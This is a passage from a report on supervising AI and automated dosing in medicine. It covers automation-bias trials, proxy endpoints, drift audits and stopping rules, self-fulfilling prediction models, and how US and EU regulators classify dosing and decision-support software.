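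Training does not reliably stop doctors from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use and limits of AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

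An AI system's explanations can make supervision worse. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which two cues about an AI's reliability, shown together, improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The 72 doctors, all trained to use AI, assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each suggestion, based on ratings from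 three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the trial tested both cues together, it cannot show which one helped. A traffic light for drug doses would be harder to build, because models trained on the same records can make the same errors.

### Loss of skill

When dosing software fails, the person supervising it has to do the job unaided. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy in Poland. Sánchez recounts that 19 experienced specialists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so differences between the patients in each period could explain part of the fall. Yuichi Mori,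 one of the researchers, told Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that more studies are needed to confirm the finding.

Randomised evidence exists for simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public a series of fraction problems, let some of them use an AI assistant, and removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the assistant could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

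A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, but was still statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, though the researchers did not randomly assign these uses. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the result may reflect a loss of motivation more than a loss of skill. The experiment is weak evidence of how years of automated dosing would affect an experienced nurse. Regular practice without the software would be a sensible precaution and would let a hospital measure whether staff can still manage without it.

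### Watching the same proxy as the machine

Even an alert, skilled supervisor will miss some failures if they see only the data the machine uses. Suppose an intensive care unit treats 600 patients a year with tight glucose control, and the harm is as large as in the NICE-SUGAR trial. Every chart shows glucose close to the target, and the better the software controls glucose, the more reassuring the charts look. About 165 patients die in a year instead of 149, but chance can easily change the number of deaths in such a unit by 10 or more from one year to the next, so staff have no reason to suspect the treatment.

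The remedy is to check something that the software does not control, and the right check depends on the fault. A finger-prick test can reveal a faulty glucose sensor, and an arterial blood test can reveal a misleading oximeter. Neither test can reveal that an accurately measured target is harmful. Detecting that requires recording patients' outcomes and comparing them with those of similar patients on another treatment.

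Clinicians already make some independent checks. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said they would want to examine the patient in ways the software could not. For example, briefly raising a patient's legs sends more blood back to the heart, which helps to show whether the patient would benefit from extra fluid. Such a test does not measure survival, but it can show that a patient does not need the recommended dose.

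Treatments whose effects appear slowly need checks over longer periods. People using automated insulin need eye examinations and weight records as well as reports of time in range. In the largest trial of automated insulin in type 2 diabetes, investigators detected the extra weight gain only because they weighed participants.

Independent checks can disappear when a system starts to act alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals usually audit X-ray reports by looking for disagreements between readers, which is impossible if no radiologist reads the image. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal. A clinic could similarly choose a random sample of patients on automatic dosing for a full examination, including those whose readings look good. If it examined only patients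 whose readings set off an alarm, it would miss anyone whose proxy measure looked normal while their health got worse.

### Drift, audits and stopping rules

A system that was safe when a hospital installed it can become less safe because of drift, which is a change over time in the data or in how well a model performs. For example, patients may become older or sicker, a new sensor may read slightly higher, or doctors may start using a drug that changes how patients respond.

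*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration. It found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019, and looked separately at sudden drift around the start of the pandemic. The study recommends regular audits, because gradual drift could be greater in a hospital with a more varied population or faster-changing care.

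Bedside staff are poorly placed to notice such problems. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning model from the software company Epic before independent researchers had evaluated it. According to Sánchez, a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Individual clinicians could not easily have noticed these error rates, because each had seen only a few alerts, one patient at a time.

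An audit is of little use unless someone has decided which results would require action. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping the system, and planning how to return to an earlier version. A hospital that uses dosing software also needs staff who can take over dosing by hand.

The table shows how a stopping rule might work for a hospital that reviews 300 patients every three months, if 1% normally have severe hypoglycaemia and 25% normally die.

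| Event | Expected number | Stop at | Chance of stopping a safe system | Increase to detect | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 3 | 8 | 1% | From 1% to 3% | 68% |
| Death | 75 | 92 | 1% | From 25% to 27.5% | 12% |

The rule would usually catch a tripling of severe hypoglycaemia within three months, but would probably miss a rise in deaths about as large as the one in NICE-SUGAR. Lowering the threshold for deaths would catch more real increases but would also stop more safe systems. Hospitals therefore need to pool their results, preferably with a comparison group. A single hospital can still act alone on events that are rare and closely linked to the dose.

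### Predictions that change the outcome

Many audits of medical AI measure how accurate its predictions are. This can be misleading, because doctors act on a prediction and so change the outcome. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and appear more accurate as a result.

In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer, and wants to spare people who will not live long enough to benefit. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

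Suppose that half of the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones, and that radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% in the first group and has no effect in the second.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival overall | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

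The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the model's AUC rises because using the model has widened the difference between the two groups. An auditor who looked only at AUC would recommend keeping the model.

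A rise in AUC can also occur because the model is helping patients. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and the treatment helped patients with a good prognosis, using the model to select those patients would save lives and so widen the gap in survival between them and patients with a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that an auditor can distinguish a beneficial rise from a harmful one in a simple setting, where doctors used to treat either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. They have not extended the proof to more complicated treatment decisions.

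A model is calibrated if, for example, 50% of patients survive when it predicts 50%. Checking calibration would reveal a change in this example, because only 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But calibration also fails when a model helps patients. The researchers prove that a model can stay perfectly calibrated after doctors start using it only if it changes no one's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. Perfect calibration both before and after is therefore a sign that the model is useless for treatment decisions.

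Retraining a model on outcomes that its own predictions influenced can hide the harm it causes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so the hospital withholds ECMO and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will not show this, because these patients never receive it.

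A successful warning can look like a forecasting error. Suppose an insulin pump predicts that glucose will fall to 60 mg/dL and stops delivering insulin, and glucose falls only to 85 mg/dL. An audit that compares the forecast with the result would count an error of 25 mg/dL, even though the pump may have prevented hypoglycaemia. If engineers retrained the model on such data without accounting for the withheld insulin, it would learn to give fewer warnings.

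If doctors come to follow a treatment policy almost every time, new records will contain very few patients who received a different dose, so researchers will have almost no one to compare with the patients who received the recommended dose.

Hospitals therefore need to record what the software advised, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. Comparing outcomes before and after installation can help, but other changes in care may have caused any difference. Both groups of researchers prefer cluster randomised trials, in which some hospitals or teams use the software and others do not. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

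### Patients as supervisors

People with insulin pumps supervise them for most of the day with no clinician present. They have information that the pump lacks, such as that they are about to run for a bus or are starting to feel shaky. But hypoglycaemia affects judgement, and some people who have had diabetes for years no longer feel its early symptoms. During sleep, pump users depend on alarms.

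Alarms need to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. If a pump gave a false alarm after one in every 200 readings, its wearer would have about ten a week, and might start silencing real alarms too. A missing alarm can also mislead people. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers who found 71% of a set of cancers on their own, but only 39% when they used an AI that had failed to flag them. A pump wearer could similarly take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

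Switching to manual mode protects the wearer from a faulty algorithm, but they then need a safe background rate and have to calculate their own doses. That rate may be out of date if the automatic mode has adapted to changes in their body but nobody has revised the manual settings. Checking those settings at each clinic visit would make the switch safer.

Users can also change what the system aims for. Someone who fears complications may choose a low glucose target, while someone who drives for a living may choose a higher one. These are legitimate preferences, and patients are often better placed than engineers to make the trade-off. A wearer who thinks the pump is too cautious can also make a less visible change by announcing a meal they do not intend to eat. With a carbohydrate ratio of 10 grams per unit and a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, a false entry of 20 grams adds 2 units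 of insulin, enough to lower glucose by 80 mg/dL. The pump's record will then show a meal that never happened, which may mislead a doctor or engineer who reviews it.

Since 2015, some people with type 1 diabetes have built their own systems using shared free software, beginning with OpenAPS, that connects commercial sensors and pumps. In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), Burnside and colleagues randomly assigned 97 children and adults to an open-source system or to a pump without automatic dosing. After 24 weeks, time in range was 14 percentage points higher with the open-source system, and nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. The result supports that particular system, used with training and technical help from a research team, but does not cover every version that people assemble at home. In 2019, the FDA had warned against unauthorised combinations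 of devices after one user needed treatment for an insulin overdose.

Users of open-source software can inspect the code and warn each other about faults, which owners of commercial pumps cannot easily do. However, no manufacturer is responsible for collecting injury reports or recalling a dangerous version. People who change the settings also tend to judge the result by their glucose readings, so a change that improved their glucose but harmed them in another way could go unnoticed for years.

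## How the United States classifies these products

American law treats an insulin pump and its software as medical devices, so companies that sell pumps have to report injuries to the FDA. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease, or to affect the body by means other than the chemical action of a drug. The FDA infers that intention from the maker's claims and the product's design, so it can classify similar software differently. For example, a heart-rate monitor for runners is usually not a device, but one that detects dangerous heart rhythms is.

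### Device classes and routes to market

Congress created three classes of device. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, which apply to all devices and include rules on labelling and injury reports. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply its own evidence that the product is safe and effective.

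FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) explains that any device not on the market before May 28, 1976 starts in class III, whatever its risk, and that its manufacturer can avoid premarket approval by one of two routes.

| Route | When a manufacturer can use it | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device, called a predicate, is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate |
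| De Novo | No suitable predicate exists | General controls, with special controls if needed, can make the device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Neither of the other routes is open | The device's own evidence gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

Tandem Diabetes Care used the De Novo route for Control-IQ, its insulin controller. The company applied in July 2019, and in December the FDA put the controller in class II and set special controls for all similar software. Other companies can now save time and money by filing a 510(k), which compares a new product with an earlier one (the predicate), in this case Control-IQ. But this means that once the FDA has accepted glucose control as proof of benefit, later manufacturers can rely on the same proxy without anyone re-examining it.

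### Decision support that escapes review

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
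3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software that uses the same biomarker can meet or fail the first criterion depending on how often it receives the measurement. The FDA counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but continuous glucose monitor readings as a pattern. In its examples, software that suggests several options for intravenous fluid based on a daily blood test can be exempt, but software that checks hourly oxygen readings for signs of deterioration is a device.

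The FDA has not made clear what counts as a pattern. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the agency removed a statement that sampling frequency was an important consideration. But the agency still cites sampling frequency in one of its examples to explain why five successive intervals between heartbeats form a pattern.

Under its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA classified software that recommended one specific treatment as a device. Covington, a law firm, notes that to avoid this, developers seemed to need to list several options even when only one was appropriate. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier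 antibiotics. The FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law, under which such software is still a device, so it could resume enforcement without a new law.

This change rarely helps dosing software, because patients usually have more than one appropriate dose. A developer could instead offer a ranked list of doses, which the FDA accepts as a recommendation, but a busy doctor may take the dose at the top.

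In 2022, the FDA held that software for urgent decisions failed the criterion on recommendations. It now judges such software by the criterion on independent review, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. It also considers how automated the software is, and warns that urgency increases automation bias.

The FDA published the new guidance on January 6, 2026, with some of the old wording still in it, and reissued it on January 29 to delete references to time-critical decisions on two pages. Several of its examples still cite both criteria. The result for developers is unchanged, because the FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions. Covington notes that the agency has not said when a decision becomes time-critical, though the FDA's examples give some indication. The agency would not enforce device requirements for software that predicts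 a patient's future risk of heart disease, but would for software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

Software that advises patients remains a device however well its advice is explained. For software that advises professionals, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm, the data it is based on and the studies that tested it, and a warning when a patient's information is missing. These explanations are useful to a doctor who has time to read them, but doctors in the simulated intensive care study did not look at the AI's explanations more often when its advice was unsafe.

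None of the four criteria concerns whether the measure that the software improves is a good guide to health. For example, software that gives kidney specialists a ranked list of epoetin doses once a month could plausibly be exempt, because monthly haemoglobin results are separate laboratory tests, the decision is not urgent, and the specialist has time to review the reasons. If it were exempt, nobody at the FDA would examine its effect on strokes or deaths. The agency expects recommendations to rest on well-accepted sources, which protects patients from eccentric targets but not from an accepted target that later proves harmful, as tight glucose control did in the NICE-SUGAR trial.

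### Special controls for insulin controllers

The FDA's rule for insulin controllers, 21 CFR 862.1356, covers software that calculates doses from glucose and other measurements and orders a connected pump to deliver them. Manufacturers must provide:

- clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic conditions
- data for each type of insulin, or a reason why they are unnecessary
- a study showing that users can operate the device safely
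- evidence that treatment stays safe if the sensor or pump loses its connection
- a stored record of commands, faults, alarms and lost connections.

The controller can normally work only with sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this purpose. Its label must warn against use in children unless evidence shows that they can use it safely. The label must also describe the device's safety, including how often severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study. The FDA can require further data after the device goes on sale to look for rare events.

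The rule leaves the choice of endpoint, number of patients and length of study to the FDA. For the Omnipod's type 2 diabetes clearance, the FDA reviewed a 13-week study of HbA1c. Because the rule defines the device's purpose as maintaining glucose control, a trial of glucose control directly tests what the manufacturer promises. The FDA identified 12 risks when it wrote the rule, including software flaws, poor sensors and users' mistakes, but it did not explicitly include the risk that a controller might reach its glucose target without improving the patient's health.

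### Guidance on closed-loop devices

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices covers a wider range of products, including ventilators, anaesthesia machines and systems that give vasopressors. It is not binding and does not assign devices to classes. The FDA asks manufacturers who use machine learning to describe the model, its training and the patients in the data, but otherwise recommends that they discuss such designs with it.

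The guidance deals with proxies more directly than the insulin rule. If doctors normally assess the whole patient before changing a treatment but the device uses only one measurement, the manufacturer should identify that difference. Manufacturers should also distinguish the quantity they want to control from the one the sensor measures. For example, a device that gives oxygen to newborns is meant to control oxygen saturation in arterial blood but may have to rely on a pulse oximeter. The manufacturer should establish how closely the oximeter's readings match arterial saturation across the intended patients.

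The FDA also warns that a controller can hide a patient's deterioration by keeping a reading steady. For example, if a patient on a vasopressor controller starts to bleed internally, the controller might keep blood pressure at 70 mmHg by raising the dose from 0.05 to 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The pressure alarm would not sound, although a nurse adjusting the drug by hand would have noticed the rising dose. The FDA therefore recommends that devices display current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

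Another warning is that a rule taken from a clinical study may affect patients differently when a controller applies it more often. If doctors in the study adjusted an infusion once an hour and the controller adjusts it every minute, the manufacturer should examine how the effects might differ.

Most of the tests the FDA describes measure how well a device controls its chosen variable, including how quickly it responds, how far it overshoots and how long it stays in range. The agency makes no specific recommendations on clinical studies because the devices and their risks vary so much. A manufacturer can therefore follow the guidance without learning whether reaching the chosen target helps patients.

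### Four products under the rules

| Product | Likely status | Evidence before sale | Is a proxy endpoint enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller | Class II, usually through a 510(k) | Clinical data, plus tests of usability, software and connections | Yes, if the manufacturer claims only to control glucose |
| Sepsis dosing advice for doctors | Device, probably De Novo or premarket approval | No specific rule, so it depends on the claim and the risks | Perhaps for a claim about blood pressure, but not for one about survival |
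| App that gives patients an insulin dose | Class II, through a 510(k) if a predicate exists | Usability and software tests, with clinical data if the differences require them | The FDA has cleared one without any clinical endpoint |
| Wellness coach that raises a sleep score | Usually outside FDA oversight | None, except validation of readings that resemble clinical ones | It needs no endpoint |

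For the insulin controller, glucose is acceptable evidence of benefit because long trials have linked lower glucose with fewer complications, at least within the range they tested. But severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis are immediate harms that patients experience, and the manufacturer has to report them even if average glucose is excellent.

Sepsis dosing advice would fail several of the criteria for exempt decision support. It would probably use continuous blood pressure readings, and it would recommend treatment for a condition that can kill within hours. The FDA's examples of devices include even software that only warns of sepsis, which weakens an argument the developers of a system like the AI Clinician might make, that advice every four hours leaves time for review.

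The evidence required would depend heavily on what the developer claimed. If the developer claimed only that the software keeps blood pressure above 65 mmHg, a trial that measured blood pressure and checked for harm might be enough. To claim that the software saves lives, the developer would have to compare deaths among thousands of patients, so developers have a strong reason to make the smaller claim. Doctors might still assume that better blood pressure means better survival.

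UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to the FDA's decision summary, a clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients then report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app gives instructions based on the clinician's plan. The law firm Steptoe says a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

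The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 as substantially equivalent to an earlier insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. In the decision summary, the entry under "Clinical Studies" is "Not applicable". The company instead provided software documentation and tests in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The FDA classified UpDoc under a rule originally meant for calculators that predict lung function.

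The decision is easier to defend because a clinician chooses the plan and the app only applies it. But the tests show only that people can use the app, not that it improves their glucose or their health. A fixed algorithm also cannot correct a mistake in the conversation. If the language model records a glucose reading of 150 mg/dL as 250, the algorithm will calculate the dose for 250. An app that learned its own dosing rules would differ much more from d-Nav, and the FDA would have good reason to ask for a clinical trial.

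The relevant document for the wellness coach is the FDA's guidance on low-risk wellness products, also revised in January 2026. National Law Review explains that a wearable can now report sleep quality, pulse and blood pressure without being regulated as a medical device, if it is non-invasive and its maker intends the readings only for wellness. The maker must validate any values that resemble those doctors use. A product does not qualify if it refers to specific diseases, guides treatment or claims medical accuracy. A coach that suggests a regular bedtime is therefore usually outside FDA oversight, but one that tells users to change their dose of sleeping pills is a medical device.

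The maker of the sleep coach does not have to show that a higher sleep score improves health. Suppose the score rewards total hours of sleep, and the coach tells someone with insomnia to go to bed two hours earlier. They might sleep 20 minutes longer and lie awake for the rest of the extra time in bed, which can make insomnia worse. The risk to any one person is small, but millions of people could use such a product without anyone collecting evidence about its effects.

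### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, this could mean frequent submissions. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer includes planned changes in its original submission and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them later without another submission. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission.

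UpDoc's plan allows the company to add languages, insulin products and ways of entering data. It also allows changes to the default range for fasting glucose, the number of readings the app averages and the maximum dose a clinician can set. Each new version must pass all its software tests, and experts must review it. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose.

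Meeting these conditions protects patients from programming errors but does not show that a new default glucose range is better for them. Clinicians can override the default, but many people leave defaults alone, so a small change could affect thousands of patients. A plan could reasonably let the company add languages without clinical data but require evidence about patients before it lowers a glucose target.

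### The 2026 paper on generative AI

Software that generates its own answers is harder to test because users can ask it almost anything and the same question can produce different replies. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to adopt its ideas.

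*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, describes the proposal, under which the FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Independence has four levels: general information, information that directs a particular action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action.

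Recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would be low risk, but telling a patient how to adjust background insulin would be high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat would be lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A developer could not lower the risk by adding "talk to your doctor". Software for patients might rank as higher risk because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

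This approach fits dosing software better than the four decision-support criteria do, because it directly considers the severity of harm. But it considers only the consequences of incorrect outputs, so software that correctly calculated the insulin needed to reach NICE-SUGAR's tight target would have made no error by that standard.

The proposed tests resemble the way doctors qualify. Examiners don't test doctors on every possible patient, so they test a sample of what doctors know and then watch them work under supervision. For software, the FDA suggests benchmark tests in ten areas, including recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions, admitting uncertainty, and calculating doses from a patient's weight and kidney function. Testers would assess the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

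Developers would then confirm the results by one or more of five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

1. Run the software on past patients' data.
2. Run it alongside real care, with its answers hidden from staff.
3. Have it deal with actors playing patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need a prospective study. The comparison with doctors has limits, because an examination predicts a doctor's competence partly through abilities it does not test, such as noticing that a patient looks ill. Language models can have very uneven abilities. In Murphy and Saenz's experiments, for example, training raised a model's average reward while its results in high-risk cases got worse. Benchmarks would detect this only if developers reported results for emergencies separately.

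For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. Agreement with clinicians is another proxy for patients' health, and it cannot reveal a mistake that most clinicians share.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would benefit from lighter requirements, strongly supports this. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the software and its users change. This argument is sound for errors that a reviewer can see, such as a wrong unit conversion or a sudden change after a supplier updates its language model.

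Monitoring is much less reliable for slow or common harms, because a single hospital would probably miss a rise in deaths as large as the one in NICE-SUGAR. Companies would have to pool data from many hospitals to detect it, and patients would be at risk in the meantime. The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency intends to use what it learns in future guidance.

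### Prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which Doctronic, a health technology company, would use AI with some autonomy to renew certain prescriptions for chronic conditions. States license doctors and pharmacists, while the FDA regulates devices, so Utah can relax its own rules but cannot exempt a product from federal law. Covington notes that the FDA's January guidance on decision support does not address AI-generated renewals.

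Renewing a prescription can be dangerous, even though it seems safer than writing a first one because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose. A dose that was right a year ago can harm a patient whose kidneys have since deteriorated. The number of prescriptions renewed on time, or the share that a doctor would also have approved, would be a convenient measure of success. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers would also need to compare their side effects and hospital admissions with those of patients who renew through a doctor.

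### Payment for better biomarkers

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, gives companies a financial reason to improve biomarkers. Under its ACCESS model, which began in July 2026, organisations that use technology to manage chronic conditions earn payments for improvements in measures such as blood pressure.

The FDA runs a companion pilot called TEMPO, in which manufacturers can ask it not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while they collect data from patients in ordinary care. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* reports that up to ten manufacturers can join in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions; established heart, kidney and metabolic conditions; chronic pain; and behavioural health. The devices must not pose a serious risk, a clinician must supervise treatment, and patients must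 give consent.

The first manufacturer the FDA chose for the pilot was Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors. One intended use of Dexcom's product is to help people with prediabetes lower their HbA1c, according to *FDA selects 1st digital health device pilot participant* in Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA says it has not yet evaluated how effective the selected devices are for their uses in the pilot.

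Payment adds a second incentive to optimise the proxy. A dosing algorithm adjusts treatment to bring blood pressure to its target, and the organisation that uses it earns more when blood pressure improves. If excessive treatment makes a patient dizzy and they fall, neither the algorithm's objective nor a payment based only on blood pressure accounts for the harm.

If an insurer pays only when a patient's systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers) falls below 130 mmHg, lowering one patient's pressure from 132 to 128 earns the payment. Lowering another's from 170 to 140 earns nothing, although that patient probably benefits far more. This formula would give an organisation under financial pressure a reason to concentrate on patients just above the threshold.

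It could also improve its results without treating anyone. If a patient's readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the lowest of three independent readings will typically be more than 8 mmHg below that average. Submitting only the lowest reading could therefore make it look as if treatment had worked. Patients who join because of an unusually high reading will also tend to have a lower reading next time.

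Paying clinics to lower blood pressure is still better than paying them for every appointment regardless of the result. Blood pressure is one of the better proxies in medicine, since large trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Paying a small clinic according to how many of its patients have strokes would mostly reward luck, because that number could easily double or halve by chance from one year to the next. In chronic pain and depression, the patient's own account of their symptoms directly measures how they feel, so payment can be tied more closely to the clinical outcome.

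The link between ACCESS and TEMPO makes the choice of measure more important. Healthcare Innovation's *Dexcom Selected as First Manufacturer in FDA's Innovative Digital Health Outcomes Program* reports that when the FDA selects TEMPO participants, it considers whether a device fits the outcomes that ACCESS measures. The same biomarker could therefore be the software's target, the basis for Medicare payment and the manufacturer's evidence of benefit to the FDA. An error in that measure, or a harm it does not capture, would affect all three.

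Medicare could reduce these risks by paying for average improvement instead of for reaching a threshold, and by using readings that the organisation cannot select. It could also reduce payments when patients fall, faint or have severe hypoglycaemia, and compare hospital admissions and deaths among patients across all participating organisations with those among similar patients outside the programme.

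## How the European Union, Britain and China classify these products

The European Union puts insulin controllers in its highest class of medical device, whereas the United States puts them in its middle class. The EU's main law on devices, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), is usually known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and has four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Manufacturers certify class I software themselves, but for higher classes they must hire a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check devices before sale.

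Class III devices get the closest checks. They also need a clinical investigation (a study in patients), with some exceptions, according to *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health software companies.

### Rule 22 and closed-loop systems

Rule 22 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts treatment devices in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". The regulation gives closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples. An automated insulin system fits the description because it measures glucose and uses the reading to set the dose.

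Without Rule 22, the controller would probably be in class IIb. Insulin pumps are in that class because they deliver a medicine in a potentially hazardous way, and software that drives a device has the same class as the device, according to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*. When several rules apply, the strictest one counts, so Rule 22 moves the system to class III. The same reasoning would apply to controllers that adjust vasopressors or anaesthetics without waiting for a person.

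A pump that makes small corrections for a healthy adult is in the same class as a controller that supports the blood pressure of a patient in shock, because the class does not depend on what the controller regulates or how quickly an error would do harm. This ranks risk crudely, but it ensures that someone outside the company examines every such product closely.

### Rule 11 and software that advises

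Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Its class depends on the harm those decisions could do:

- class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health
- class IIb if they may cause a serious deterioration or lead to surgery
- class IIa otherwise.

Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if a change in a vital sign could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I, but *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, an analysis by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, finds virtually no software in that class.

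Unlike the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, Rule 11 refers to harm from the decision, whether or not the software made a mistake. Software that gives correct advice on reaching NICE-SUGAR's tight glucose target could therefore be in class III.

European regulators explain the rule in their guidance document MDCG 2019-11, which they revised in June 2025 (European Commission, *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025). The guidance puts software that analyses brain images to decide how to treat an acute stroke in class III. An app that detects an abnormal heartbeat and informs a doctor is in class IIb, and software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in class IIa.

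The chemotherapy example is hard to reconcile with Rule 11, because the wrong chemotherapy can kill. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, assigns class III to an app that calculates chemotherapy doses. The guidance puts the ranking software in a lower class because it also considers how directly the software's output leads to treatment, an idea from an international forum.

### The IMDRF categories

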